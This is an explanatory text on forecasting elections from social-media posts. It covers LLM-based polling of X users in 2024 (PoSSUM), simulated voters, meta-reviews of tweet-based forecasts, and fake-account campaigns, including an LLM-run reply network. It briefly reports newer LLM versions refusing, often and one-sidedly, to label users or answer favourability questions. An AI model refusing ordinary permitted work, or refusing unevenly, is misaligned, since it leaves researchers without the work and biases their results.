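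Posts are more useful where polls are scarce. Beauchamp proposed learning how posts relate to polls in polled states, then using those relationships to estimate support in unpolled states, and perhaps in smaller areas or over periods shorter than a day. An analyst can test this by hiding all the polls from one state, estimating support there using the relationships learned in the other states, and comparing the estimate with the hidden polls. The test is weaker for local elections, where people may use different words and there may be no polls to hide.

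## Polling accounts with large language models: the 2024 US test

A single post often doesn't show whom its author supports, but a few dozen posts from the same account may. An LLM can read them together and fill in a survey questionnaire for the user. Roberto Cerina tested this with a protocol called PoSSUM, running five polls of the 2024 US presidential race between 15 August and 26 October. They covered 4,982 X users. Cerina and Duch (2024) reported the first two polls in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* three weeks before the vote. Both had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris within a point of each other, as most other polls did.

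The LLM was the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its training data ended in October 2023, so it included neither the election result nor the news that Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the candidate.

### From an account to a survey response

Take an invented user called Dana, whose profile reads "hotel receptionist, Raiders fan, Las Vegas".

1. The program searches X for people who have posted in the past week about the candidates or about a trending topic. It finds Dana because she posted about Sunday's football game.
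2. The program drops users who give no location and users it has polled in the last 30 days. The LLM then reads Dana's profile and her football post, and answers two questions: whether the account belongs to a real person, and which US state that person lives in. Bots, organisations and people abroad go no further.
3. From the same scraps, the LLM infers Dana's sex, age, ethnicity, household income and 2020 vote. The program has a quota for each combination, based on its share of the adult population. The LLM puts Dana down as a white woman aged 35 to 44 with an income of $50,000 to $75,000 who voted for Trump in 2020. The poll needs one more of those, so Dana stays in, and the program will reject the next user like her.
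4. The program downloads Dana's last 40 posts. It takes only 20 from users it found through a post about the candidates, because they write about politics more often.
5. The LLM goes through the whole questionnaire, now using all the posts. For each question it explains its reasoning, picks one answer from a list and scores how speculative the answer is, from 0 to 100. The explanation has to come first because an LLM builds on the text it has already written. A reason given afterwards would only justify the choice.

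Small changes in wording can change an LLM's answers, so the program asks about Dana's vote in four ways. One prompt lists the standard candidates, and another lists only those on the ballot in Nevada. A third adds Nevada's past results, and the fourth asks about Dana's vote together with her other characteristics. Dana has complained about grocery prices and shared a clip mocking Harris. If three prompts produce "Trump" and one produces "did not vote", the program records a vote for Trump.

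Dana's answers form one row in a table of about a thousand rows. Cerina fits a multilevel model to the table and weights its predictions to the population, as in the post-stratification described earlier. The model uses sex, age, ethnicity, income, state and 2020 vote, along with each state's 2020 results. Dana never learns that she took part, which raises questions under privacy law.

Suppose Dana is actually Mexican American and voted for Biden in 2020. The poll has her 2024 vote right, but it records her as a loyal white Republican instead of a Hispanic voter who switched parties.

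### How reliably an LLM can read an account

Cerina did not check the 2024 labels against users' own reports. The closest evidence comes from *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025), which applied an earlier version of the method to tweets from the 2020 campaign. Both GPT-3.5 and paid online workers inferred each user's characteristics from ten tweets and a profile.

Their published counts for the 2020 vote cover 3,537 users. Where the LLM and the worker both chose one of the two main parties, they chose the same one 97% of the time. The workers judged that 354 people would not vote, and the LLM agreed on only 71 of them. This suggests that an account shows which main party a person supports much more clearly than whether they will vote, though agreement does not prove that either the LLM or the worker was right.

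The LLM and the workers also differed over income. Cerina and Duch estimate that replacing a worker with the LLM would move about 590 people in every 1,000 into the top income bracket (over $100,000 a year). Such errors affect the final estimate because the program uses income for both quotas and weighting.

Many accounts give the LLM little evidence. For 2,814 of the 4,982 users in the 2024 polls, the LLM gave a speculation score above 80 to at least one characteristic that the model needed. Such guesses can still be informative, because someone who never mentions an election may still give clues to their politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, a 2026 study of forum posts, starts from the observation that visible preferences, such as driving a pickup truck, correlate with political views.

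Leaving out the speculative records made the state estimates considerably worse, partly because it shrank the final poll to 377 users with a known state. Cerina argues that the LLM's guesses in those records also helped correct the sample's bias by drawing on what it had learned in training. If so, some of the poll's accuracy came from the LLM's general knowledge of American voters rather than from the users' posts.

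### The final poll

The last poll ran from 17 to 26 October and covered about 1,050 users. It predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states plus Washington, DC), missing only Nevada, and gave Trump a 65% chance of winning the presidency.

Cerina measures the error on the state margins by the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( average of the squared errors )

Errors of 2, 2 and 10 points have squares of 4, 4 and 100, which average 36, so the RMSE is 6 points. The mean absolute error is 4.7 points. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses more weight.

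The RMSE on the margin between Trump and Harris was 7.3 points across all the contests and about 3 points in the seven swing states. The largest errors were in safe states, where the model pulled the estimates too far towards the national average. If a state votes Republican by 40 points and the estimate is 28, the error is 12 points but the predicted winner is still correct.

The sample had about 1,050 users, an average of about 20 per state. A random sample of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the state estimates had to come mostly from the model and the 2020 results it contained.

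The poll's intervals were also too narrow. About 90% of the results should have fallen inside its 90% intervals, but only 61% did. The intervals were more reliable in the swing states, where only Arizona's result fell outside. One election cannot show whether 65% was the right probability for a Trump win.

To compare PoSSUM with conventional polls, Cerina took each pollster's latest poll in each state and calculated both errors for the same places.

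| Pollster | PoSSUM's RMSE compared with the pollster's (points) |
|---|---|
| CNN/SSRS | 3.3 lower |
| Washington Post/George Mason | 1.8 lower |
| YouGov | 1.1 lower |
| Marist | 0.5 lower |
| New York Times/Siena | 0.5 lower |
| Morning Consult | 0.6 higher |
| Trafalgar | 0.7 higher |
| Emerson | 1.4 higher |
| Fabrizio/McLaughlin | 1.4 higher |
| ActiVote | 2.1 higher |
| AtlasIntel | 2.2 higher |

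PoSSUM was about as accurate as the average pollster. Cerina thinks the comparison favours the other pollsters, since they could choose states where they expected to do well. But it could also favour PoSSUM, because another pollster's latest poll in a state might date from as early as 25 July. PoSSUM leaned less towards the Democrats than most highly rated pollsters, which helped because polls generally understated Trump that year, but would put it at a disadvantage in a year when polls understate the Democrats.

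### What the posts added

The method called 50 of 51 contests correctly, but 45 of the 51 went to the same party as in 2020. The six that changed were Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Biden had won each of them by less than 3 points. Any method that started from the 2020 results and detected a modest national swing to Trump would have called most of them correctly.

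PoSSUM estimated that swing at 2.5 points on the margin, which implied that Harris would win the national vote by about 2 points. The actual swing was 5.9 points. The table below, calculated from the certified results, compares PoSSUM with two simple baselines. One repeats each state's 2020 margin, and the other adds PoSSUM's 2.5-point swing to that margin.

| Method | Right winner (of 51) | RMSE, all states | RMSE, swing states |
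|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 2020 margins | 45 | about 5 | about 4 |
| 2020 margins plus 2.5 points | 50 | about 3 | about 2 |
| PoSSUM's state estimates | 50 | 7.3 | about 3 |

Adding a single number from PoSSUM to the 2020 margins would have predicted as many winners correctly as PoSSUM did, though Nevada only narrowly, with less than half the error. Across the country, PoSSUM's state estimates were less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since 2020. Even for the seven swing states, the estimates gave little information about how the states differed and did not rank them in the right order.

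The 2020 back-test had a similar result. Cerina and Duch reported an RMSE of 6 points on the state margins, compared with 3 for adding the true national swing to the 2016 results. Nobody could have known the true swing before the election, but their method also relied on national polling averages to correct for who was on Twitter, and on GPT-3.5, whose training data included the 2020 result.

The back-test supports reading more tweets from each account. The error rose to 10 points when the LLM was given five tweets per user instead of ten, even though the sample was nearly seven times as large. The error with the workers' labels was 11 points.

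The national swing is therefore the main information PoSSUM could have gained from the 2024 posts. PoSSUM got the direction of the swing right, and its estimate was slightly closer to the result than YouGov's 1.9 points. But the LLM might have picked up some of the swing in training, because polls in October 2023 already showed Trump roughly level with Biden. Cerina acknowledges that an LLM given only demographic profiles might have done as well, but did not test this.

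There is some evidence that PoSSUM detected changes within groups. The table gives each group's swing to Trump since 2020. Nobody knows exactly how each group voted, so the benchmark is the average of other polls.

| Group | PoSSUM | Other polls |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Women | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| White | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| College degree | 3.5 | 13.5 |
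| No college degree | 0.7 | 0.7 |

PoSSUM matched the other polls on Black voters but missed nearly all of the shift among Hispanic voters. YouGov found the Hispanic shift, with a swing of 13.9 points, but largely missed the one among Black voters, with a swing of 0.5 points.

Cerina suspects that the LLM relied on stereotypes and labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white, as it did with Dana. That would help explain why PoSSUM underestimated Trump in Arizona and Nevada. The gap among graduates may have arisen because Cerina replaced education with income in the quotas and the model after a pilot. Cerina now regrets not testing that choice properly.

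Inferring the 2020 vote from 2024 posts could also hide a swing. Suppose 100 voters split evenly in 2020, and five Biden voters then move to Trump, giving him 55%. If the LLM labels all of Trump's current supporters as 2020 Trump voters, it records 55 people who voted Republican both times and 45 who voted Democratic both times. Weighting the sample to match the 50–50 split in 2020 then lowers Trump's current share to 50%, which removes the swing. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it would produce the kind of underestimate that PoSSUM made.

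The state estimates from the five polls combined overstated support for minor candidates, by an average of 3.6 points for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points for Cornel West. Kennedy had been polling strongly when the LLM's training data ended, and the prompts did not mention that he had since endorsed Trump. The search terms also named the minor candidates, which may have brought in too many of their supporters.

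It is still unclear whether PoSSUM can track changes in support during a campaign. Its five national estimates probably did not rise and fall with the polling average, but five polls of about 1,000 users are too few to be sure, and YouGov also did poorly on the same test.

### Asking an LLM without showing it any posts

Asking an LLM directly what voters think, without using any accounts, is much cheaper. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, examined predictions that researchers had collected from LLMs almost daily during the 2024 campaign. They asked the LLMs what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine LLM set-ups in the Harris comparison overestimated her favourability, by roughly 10 to 40 points compared with five ordinary polls. The errors for Trump were smaller, between 5 and 10 points.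 Internet access did not consistently make the predictions more accurate.

GPT-4o was among the worst, estimating that over 80% of voters viewed Harris favourably. In PoSSUM, where the same model family read real accounts, the estimated national margin was off by 3.3 points. The two figures measure different things, and PoSSUM also used quotas, weighting and the 2020 results. But they show that an LLM can be useful for labelling people even when its own estimate of public opinion is far off.

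Another approach is to simulate voters one at a time. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, including their age, education, region, income and interest in politics. For each profile, the model estimated the probability of voting in the 2021 parliamentary election and of choosing each party. A person with a 60% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing the party ANO, for example, added 0.3 of a vote to ANO's total.

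The totals came close to the official result, but the models' training data ran to October 2023 or later, so it may have included that result. Neruda and colleagues asked the models for the result directly to see how much they had learned about it, and present their work as a method for studying LLMs, not for forecasting. Individual answers could be strange, and the smallest model gave 61% of the respondents no chance of voting.

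Simulated people also tend to be too alike. Neruda and colleagues cite earlier work by Bisbee and others in which simulated answers matched a real survey's averages but varied much less. Nearly half of the estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from those in the human data.

It may be better to ask an LLM for the spread of answers across a whole group than to simulate individuals. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that LLMs did better this way, and that their errors varied predictably between questions and groups. A pollster could therefore use the LLM where it is usually accurate and interview people elsewhere. That might work for long-standing issues, but it is riskier late in a campaign, when the pollster most needs to know what has changed since the LLM was trained.

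Companies already sell simulated opinion. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes how synthetic voters have spread through the polling industry. It also reports a company founder's demonstration of an AI interviewer that talks to people by phone. Unlike synthetic voters, the interviewer collects new answers from real people.

The usual margin of error means little for synthetic voters, because it measures the chance error in drawing a random sample of real voters. Simulating a million people would shrink it almost to zero without making the estimate more accurate. After a wrong call by Aaru, a firm that polls simulated people, its co-founder Cameron Fink still argued that 53–47 was not significantly different from 48–52 and so was "within the margin of error", according to Al-Sibai in Futurism.

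### Repeating the test

PoSSUM needed an LLM that would profile people. OpenAI released newer versions of GPT-4o during the campaign, but they refused so often that Cerina kept using the May version. Refusals shrink a poll's sample, and can also bias it if the LLM declines to label more of one candidate's supporters than the other's. This is a realistic worry, because Parikh and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict Harris's favourability but answered the same question about Trump. An analyst should therefore test the LLM for refusals before the campaign, and check whether the users it refused to label differ from those it labelled.

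Research on the task has continued despite refusals. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) studied models that are given only a username and look up the profile themselves. This could save analysts from having to download posts, but would give them less control over what the LLM reads.

Nobody can repeat the 2024 polls exactly, because OpenAI has since changed its models, and newer ones may have been trained on data that includes the election result. The method needs to be tested on new elections, with the estimates published before the vote. As of December 2026, there appears to be no later PoSSUM poll and no independent replication, so its live record still covers only one election. Cerina has since supervised a student project at the University of Amsterdam's ILLC, *Building and Surveying Synthetic Voters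 with LLMs*, but it uses invented voter profiles instead of real accounts.

A better test could be run at any time. Cerina suggests surveying people who also share their accounts and comparing their answers with the LLM's labels. Running the same LLM on those people's demographic profiles alone would show how much their posts add.

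## How close the estimates have come to results and polls

Researchers have tried simpler methods than PoSSUM's on many elections, mostly with tweets, and several teams have reviewed the results. In *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020) found a mean error of 4.8 points across 157 estimates of vote share. In a two-way race, an error that size changes the margin by 9.6 points, so a candidate heading for a 9-point win could appear to be losing. By comparison, the average national poll in 2024 missed each US presidential candidate's share by about 1.3 points.

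Even 4.8 points is probably too kind to the method, because many of the researchers already knew the result when they made their estimates.

### What the reviews found

In May 2012, Gayo-Avello reviewed the literature and found no paper that had predicted a future result. The researchers had all analysed past elections and argued that tweets could have predicted the outcome.

The journal version of Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis, published in 2013, compared 16 attempts to predict elections held between 2008 and 2012 and judged about half successful. Gayo-Avello thought this close to chance, since most of the races had only two serious contenders. The evidence is also weaker than 16 independent attempts would provide, because six of them covered 2010 Senate races and came from one team that included Gayo-Avello.

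Skoric and colleagues' first review, *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (2019), covered 45 studies that estimated election results. Its 161 error figures averaged 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so some estimates were close and others far off. Their 2020 review covered 74 studies, including some that estimated poll ratings instead of results. Both reviews concluded that social-media estimates were less accurate than polls on average.

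The 2020 review also compared methods. "Structure" here means mentions, likes, followers, a candidate's position in the network of users, and everything else except the wording of posts.

| What the estimate used | Number of estimates | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 103 | 5.0 |
| Sentiment from a word list | 30 | 6.4 |
| Sentiment from machine learning | 74 | 3.6 |
| Word list and structure | 5 | 4.8 |
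| Machine learning and structure | 20 | 2.1 |

An average error of 2.1 points would be respectable for a poll, but the rows come from different elections, and researchers who used more careful methods may also have had easier elections to predict. Many of the estimates also come from the same few studies. The 161 error figures in the 2019 review came from at most 45 studies, so one team's lucky result in a single election could shift the average for a small group.

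*A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based on Social Media Data* (Brito, Filho and Adeodato, 2021) examined 83 studies of elections from 2008 to 2019. It found that the most popular approach, counting tweets or measuring their sentiment, had rarely succeeded, and that models trained on polls had done better.

Two years later, the same team's *Stop trying to predict elections only with twitter* (2023) analysed nine reviews published between 2013 and 2021 and reported near-unanimous agreement that the predictions were no better than chance. The team compared the field to the straw polls that newspapers and magazines ran before 1936, and attributed the poor predictions to biased samples, changing platforms and arbitrary choices by researchers.

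Calling the estimates "no better than chance" overstates what Skoric and colleagues found, though it fairly describes attempts to name the winner of a two-way race. Someone guessing the shares of six parties at random would usually be off by much more than 4.8 points, so many of the estimates did contain information, but usually less than the previous election's result or the polls.

*From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* (Maruyama and Digiampietri, 2026), the newest review, covers 80 studies published from 2020 to 2025 and spanning 31 countries. They were selected from 133 papers read in full after a search of three databases. Twitter supplied 80% of the social-media data. Thirty-four studies estimated vote percentages, and another 34 tried only to predict the winner.

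Maruyama and Digiampietri agree with the earlier reviewers about the problems of unrepresentative users, sarcasm, fake accounts and the lack of common standards. They also found no sign that social-media estimates had become more accurate than polls since 2020. They did not average the errors, because they thought differences between countries, voting systems and measures would make an average misleading. Their conclusion therefore reflects only an absence of evidence, and some newer methods could still be much better. They also included studies that used no posts, such as forecasts from economic data or past results.

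They give one average, a mean error of 2.3 points that they attribute to Skoric and colleagues, but it is wrong. That figure matches the best-performing group in the 2019 review, which combined the content of posts with network data and contained only nine estimates. The average error across all estimates was about twice as large. Quoting 2.3 points as the method's normal error would make it look nearly as accurate as polling.

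### Eight elections with comparable errors

For his meta-analysis, Gayo-Avello calculated the error of predicting that each election would repeat the previous result. The table compares this baseline with the errors of the estimates from tweets and, where known, those of the polls. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points. For the US in 2008, the poll figure is half the average error on the margin in state polls.

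| Election | Tweet counts | Sentiment | Previous result | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (seven states) | 15.9 | 13.1 | 5.9 | about 1.8 |
| Germany, 2009 | 1.7 | – | 3.8 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| US Senate, 2010 (six states) | 17.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 | – |
| Ireland, 2011 | 5.6 | 3.7 (with polls) | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 5.2 | – | 3.4 | Banned |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 0.9 | 2.0 (with polls) | 2.4 | – |
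| French president, 2012 run-off | – | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| French parliament, 2012 first round | – | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

None of these teams published its estimate before the vote.

Counting tweets predicted three of six elections more accurately than assuming the previous result would repeat. Where it was less accurate, its errors were much larger. Its average error across all six elections was 7.7 points, compared with 5.1 for the previous-result baseline.

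The best figure in the table is the 0.9 points for the Dutch Senate, from tweets collected over one week. Gayo-Avello calculated it from the seat estimates of Erik Tjong Kim Sang and Johan Bos, who concluded that counting tweets was not a good way to predict the election. They tried to improve the counts by adding sentiment and using poll data to correct for users' politics, but by Gayo-Avello's calculation this made the estimate worse.

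Sentiment estimates beat the previous election's result in five elections out of six, but most of those wins are less impressive than they look. In the 2010 Senate races and the French run-off, predicting 50% for each candidate would have been closer still. In Ireland and the Netherlands, the estimates used polls as well as tweets, and the Irish estimate still had more than twice the polls' error. In the first round of the French parliamentary election, the researchers used only tweets and did much better than the previous result, though their error was twice that of the polls.

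Successes were also hard to repeat. Counting mentions worked in Germany in 2009, but in 2013 its error was 7.4 points, about twice the error from predicting the same result as in the previous election.

### Brazil, India and the United States

Later studies are larger, but they often leave out the numbers needed for a comparison like this one.

In *Predição do resultado das eleições presidenciais do Brasil baseado em tuítes*, de Paula Filho and Garcia collected about 3.2 million tweets to test whether they could reveal the winner of Brazil's 2014 presidential election, and concluded that tweets alone were enough to estimate the outcome. Dilma Rousseff won the run-off with 51.6% of the vote, and the last Datafolha poll had put her on 52%. A random guess would pick the winner of the run-off half the time, whereas matching the poll's accuracy would require an estimate within half a point of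 the result. The abstract gives the number of users as more than 460 million, over twice Brazil's population and far more than the number of tweets. This is presumably an error, but readers need the correct number to know how many people the estimate represents.

Fifteen of the 80 studies in Maruyama and Digiampietri's review are about India. At least four of those on the 2019 general election predicted only the winner, and one of the four compared its prediction with the result without calculating any error. The winner was not hard to predict, because the governing BJP had led the polls. It won again with a larger majority, so simply picking the governing party would also have been right. A vote-share estimate would have been a better test, and Chauhan and colleagues published one with its mean absolute error in 2023, four years after the election.

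The United States has the most studies, 27 of the 80. Many of them report the percentage of states in which the model predicted the winner correctly. Maruyama and Digiampietri give the example of a model that is right in 45 of 50 states, an accuracy of 90%. Copying the 2016 map would have scored the same in 2020, since only Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin switched parties. Copying the 2012 map would have scored 88% in 2016. A model's accuracy is therefore meaningful only if it beats these figures, and the states that matter are the five or six that switched.

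"Accuracy" can refer to two different things in the same paper. A sentiment classifier may label 92.9% of posts correctly, while the forecast is right about the winner in 28 of 29 states. Someone skimming the abstract can easily mistake the classifier's accuracy for the forecast's.

One line of American research avoids labelling altogether by using polls that Twitter users post themselves, in which other users click on the candidate they prefer. According to PsyPost's *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias but these researchers have a fix*, these polls leaned heavily towards Donald Trump, but reweighting them by characteristics such as age, gender and ideology reduced the error to 1 or 2% in the best cases. This suggests that reweighting can remove much of the bias when people state their choice directly, but an analyst who has only ordinary posts must still work out whom each author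 supports.

PoSSUM still provides the clearest result for 2024. Its national estimate was off by about 1.7 points per candidate, a slightly larger error than the average national poll's. Some of its polls were public before the vote, which is rare in this literature. The newest review's searches ended in early 2025, too early to include most studies of the previous year's many elections.

### Why the published record looks better than the method

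The simplest reason published estimates come close to election results is that researchers usually know the result before they start. Even an honest researcher has to choose keywords, dates, parties and a way of counting. If the first estimate is 12 points off, they will look for a mistake and probably find something to change, but they will write up an estimate that is 1 point off without the same check.

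Suppose that any one version of the analysis has a 20% chance of landing within 2 points of the result by luck. For ten independent versions, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

Versions that use the same tweets are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. But there are often more than ten versions to choose from. In the German data from 2009, changing only the dates made the error vary between 1.5 and 3.3 points.

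Researchers can also choose what counts as success after seeing the result. Gayo-Avello gives an example from his own study of the 2008 US presidential election. The tweets he collected correctly pointed to an Obama victory nationally, so he could have reported a successful prediction, even though they also wrongly pointed to Obama winning Texas.

Failed forecasts are less likely to be published than successful ones, which Gayo-Avello calls the file-drawer effect. Suppose 40 teams use a worthless method to predict a close two-way race, and 20 happen to be right. If 16 of the successful teams and 4 of the others publish, 80% of the 20 published papers will report a correct prediction. A reviewer who averages these papers will overestimate the method's accuracy, even if every paper is honest. We don't know how many failed forecasts went unpublished, so we can't correct the reviews' averages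 for them.

Most studies also cover very few races. Take a method that is no better than tossing a coin and apply it to four two-way races. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely patterns of right and wrong calls. One of them has all four right, and four have exactly three right, so

chance of three or more = (4 + 1) ÷ 16 = 0.3125

Coin tosses would therefore get at least three of the four races right 31% of the time. If ten teams each tossed coins for four races, the chance that at least one team got three or more right would be 98%, and the chance that at least one got all four would be 48%. Luck is much less likely to produce the same success rate over a longer record. Coin tosses would get 15 or more of 20 races right only 2% of the time.

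Even the coin is often too easy to beat. American incumbents who stand again win about nine times in ten, according to a paper by Panagiotis Metaxas, Eni Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello. Someone who always picked them would call three or more of four such races correctly with a probability of

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.656 + 0.292 = 0.948

So three out of four is a poor score in races of that kind, even though it sounds like a good one.

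About half the figures in Skoric and colleagues' 2019 review were R² values or similar statistics, which show how closely the estimates and results follow a straight line, not how far apart they are. A method can have a perfect R² and be badly wrong. Suppose three parties win 30, 33 and 37% of the vote, and the estimates are 10, 31 and 59%. The estimates exaggerate every difference between the parties sevenfold, so R² is 1, but the mean absolute error is 14.7 points.

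In the 2020 review, word lists had a higher average R² than machine learning (0.69 against 0.41) but also a higher average error (6.4 points against 3.6). The two sets of figures come partly from different studies, but a researcher could still make either method look better by choosing which statistic to report. The error is more useful to a forecaster who needs vote shares.

Many studies do not give a statistic for how close their estimates came to the result. In 21 of the 80 studies that Maruyama and Digiampietri reviewed, the researchers made at least some of these comparisons in words or charts. When a study offers nothing else, readers cannot compare its accuracy with that of a poll or another method.

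### The case for using posts anyway

Defenders of the method argue that posts are useful where polls are scarce, show changes in opinion early, and improve forecasts when combined with other information. Few of them now propose replacing polls with posts.

Singapore is a good test of the first argument because it bans polls during election campaigns. In 2011, Marko Skoric and others collected tweets by about 13,000 politically engaged Singaporeans in the five weeks before the general election. Each party's share of the tweets differed from its share of the vote by 5.2 points on average. Predicting a repeat of the previous result would have been off by 3.4 points. The tweets gave a reasonable picture of the national result but did worse in local districts, where a lack of polls is usually most serious. The researchers thought that limits on the press and a lack of real competition also made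 the election harder to predict.

The wider evidence is a little more favourable. In the 2020 review, estimates from posts had an average error of 4.6 points in hybrid regimes, which hold elections but fall well short of full democracy, and 4.9 points in full democracies. The estimates were therefore no worse where reliable polls are likely to be harder to find. But they were not good in either kind of country, and only 29 of them came from hybrid regimes.

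Researchers have mostly worked where polls are plentiful. South Africa is the only African country in Maruyama and Digiampietri's review, and the study listed for its 2019 election used economic data, not posts. Only 4 of the 80 studies in the review dealt with municipal elections, and 7 with states or provinces. Posts may help predict elections where polls are scarce, but hardly anyone has tested this. The most successful models also use polls to learn how posts relate to votes, so they can't be trained where there are no polls.

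Skoric and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism for the second argument. They suggest that politically active people debate an issue first and the wider public follows, so the opinions of an unrepresentative minority today could show what the wider public will think later. The research described earlier on the 2012 and 2016 US campaigns gives this some support, since tweets helped predict polls that had not yet come out.

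In other tests, Twitter matched the polls poorly. Gayo-Avello describes a study of the 2012 Republican primaries in which changes in Twitter sentiment had little to do with changes in the polls. The researchers suspected that Twitter users were more liberal than the public, perhaps because they were younger. Gayo-Avello also describes work by Amy Mitchell and Paul Hitlin of the Pew Research Center, who compared reactions to political events on Twitter with surveys from the same time. The reactions on Twitter were more liberal than public opinion on some occasions and more conservative on others, apparently because different people joined in each time.

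That finding is a serious problem for anyone tracking change, because comparing one day with the next cancels out a bias only if the bias is constant. Following a fixed group of users through the campaign could reduce the problem. Without such a group, a sudden shift in posts is weak grounds for changing a forecast, though it is a good reason to commission a poll.

The third argument has the best evidence, though the gains vary. Avishay Livne and colleagues built a model to predict the winners of the 2010 US congressional elections. It was right 81.5% of the time using facts such as party and incumbency, 83.8% when they added the candidates' tweets, and about 88% when they also added the network of who followed whom. Gayo-Avello considered the first gain negligible and the second noticeable but not substantial. The data came from a single election year, so the network might not help as much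 in another.

The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. Brito and Adeodato (2022), in *Measuring the performances of politicians on social media*, studied the main candidates' own posts in Latin American elections, starting 300 days before each vote. The average public response per post correlated strongly with the votes a candidate received, although the strength of the correlation differed between countries. The number of posts had either no correlation or a negative correlation with votes, so a model that simply counts posts would be adding noise.

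Combinations also did well in Skoric and colleagues' table, where machine learning with structure had the lowest error of any method. The error for combining platforms was even lower, at 0.8 points, but that figure comes from just two estimates. Both results are for combinations of social-media data, so they don't show what posts add to a forecast that already includes polls. In the tests described earlier, the effect of adding posts to such a forecast ranged from a small gain to a loss.

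Of the 80 studies in the newest review, 59 used a single type of data. Maruyama and Digiampietri suggest that researchers may avoid combining sources because of the cost and difficulty, or because they have seen no consistent evidence that it improves the estimates.

### Checks for judging a forecast

Gayo-Avello's advice from 2012 still covers much of what a reader should ask about a forecast made from posts. His first suggestion was that anyone with a method should use it on an election that has not happened yet. Readers can check the following:

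1. Did the forecaster publish the numbers before the vote, with a date that others can verify? If not, treat the work as an explanation of the result.
2. Did they fix the keywords, dates, parties and counting rule in advance? If not, ask how much the estimate changes under other reasonable choices.
3. What is the error on vote shares, and how does it compare with repeating the last result, predicting an even split and averaging the final polls?
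4. If the claim is about naming winners, how many races were close, and how many would the incumbent rule have called correctly?
5. Where are the forecaster's other predictions? One success means little without the full list, including the misses.
6. Whom does the estimate count? Look for the number of users as well as posts, evidence that they can vote in the election, and the weights used to match them to the electorate.
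7. How often does the program label each candidate's supporters correctly, in a random sample of posts that people have checked by hand?
8. If the model includes polls, how accurate is it with the posts taken out?
9. What did the forecaster do to find fake or coordinated accounts, and how far did the estimate move after removing them?

A forecast that fails the first check has not yet predicted anything, though it can still be useful research. A forecast that passes the first three checks is worth comparing with the polls, regardless of its method.

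## Fake accounts and coordinated posting that distort the estimate

Anyone who can open an account can change an estimate built on public posts. Campaigns, companies and governments have run automated accounts, paid people to post and organised volunteers to spread the same message. The staff of a foreign operation cannot vote in the election, and organised supporters, who usually can, have only one vote each however much they post.

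A modest number of posts is enough. Suppose an analyst collects 10,000 genuine posts, split evenly between candidates A and B, and someone adds *x* false posts for A. A's measured share becomes (5,000 + *x*) ÷ (10,000 + *x*), which reaches 55% when *x* is about 1,111. In general, with *N* genuine posts, a true share *p* and a target share *s*,

false posts needed = *N* × (*s* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Small contests are the easiest to distort because the number of false posts needed is proportional to *N*. In a local race with 1,000 genuine posts, 111 false ones have the same effect.

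### The Massachusetts "Twitter bomb"

The first well-documented case is from the 2010 Senate race between Martha Coakley and Scott Brown. On 15 January, four days before the vote, someone set up nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyCatholic". In 138 minutes these accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users, nearly all of whom had just tweeted about the race. Each tweet linked to a website that used part of a Coakley speech out of context to claim falsely that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms. Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017) recall in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* that they noticed the attack only because they were already collecting every tweet that named either candidate. Gayo-Avello attributes the attack to a Republican group.

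Twitter suspended all nine accounts, but 143 of the recipients had already retweeted the message, to an estimated audience of 61,732. One of them, the journalist John Carney, added "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" An analyst who treated every retweet as agreement would have counted him as an opponent of Coakley.

Science News notes that it is impossible to know whether the bomb changed any votes, but we can estimate its effect on a forecast. In the six days before the election, Gayo-Avello and colleagues counted 52,116 tweets naming Coakley and 44,654 naming Brown. If that count includes all 929 tweets from the bomb, they raised Coakley's estimated vote share from 53.4% to 53.9%, because every mention counts as support, even an insult. A sentiment count should have lowered her estimate, but the word list classified few of these tweets as negative.

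Real supporters also distorted the count that month. Google had just begun showing recent tweets near the top of its search results, and Mustafaraj and Metaxas found people repeating the same messages to keep them there. Anyone counting tweets would have counted the repeats too.

### An American network in 2024

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that used a large language model to reply to posts. The accounts published over 130,000 replies between January and September 2024. Most of the political replies supported Donald Trump or other Republicans, and many of the rest were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal.

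Few people responded to the network, which by mid-September had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 replies it posted. Linvill and Warren think the aim was to make support look wider than it was. They also think the operator was probably American, though they could not identify who it was.

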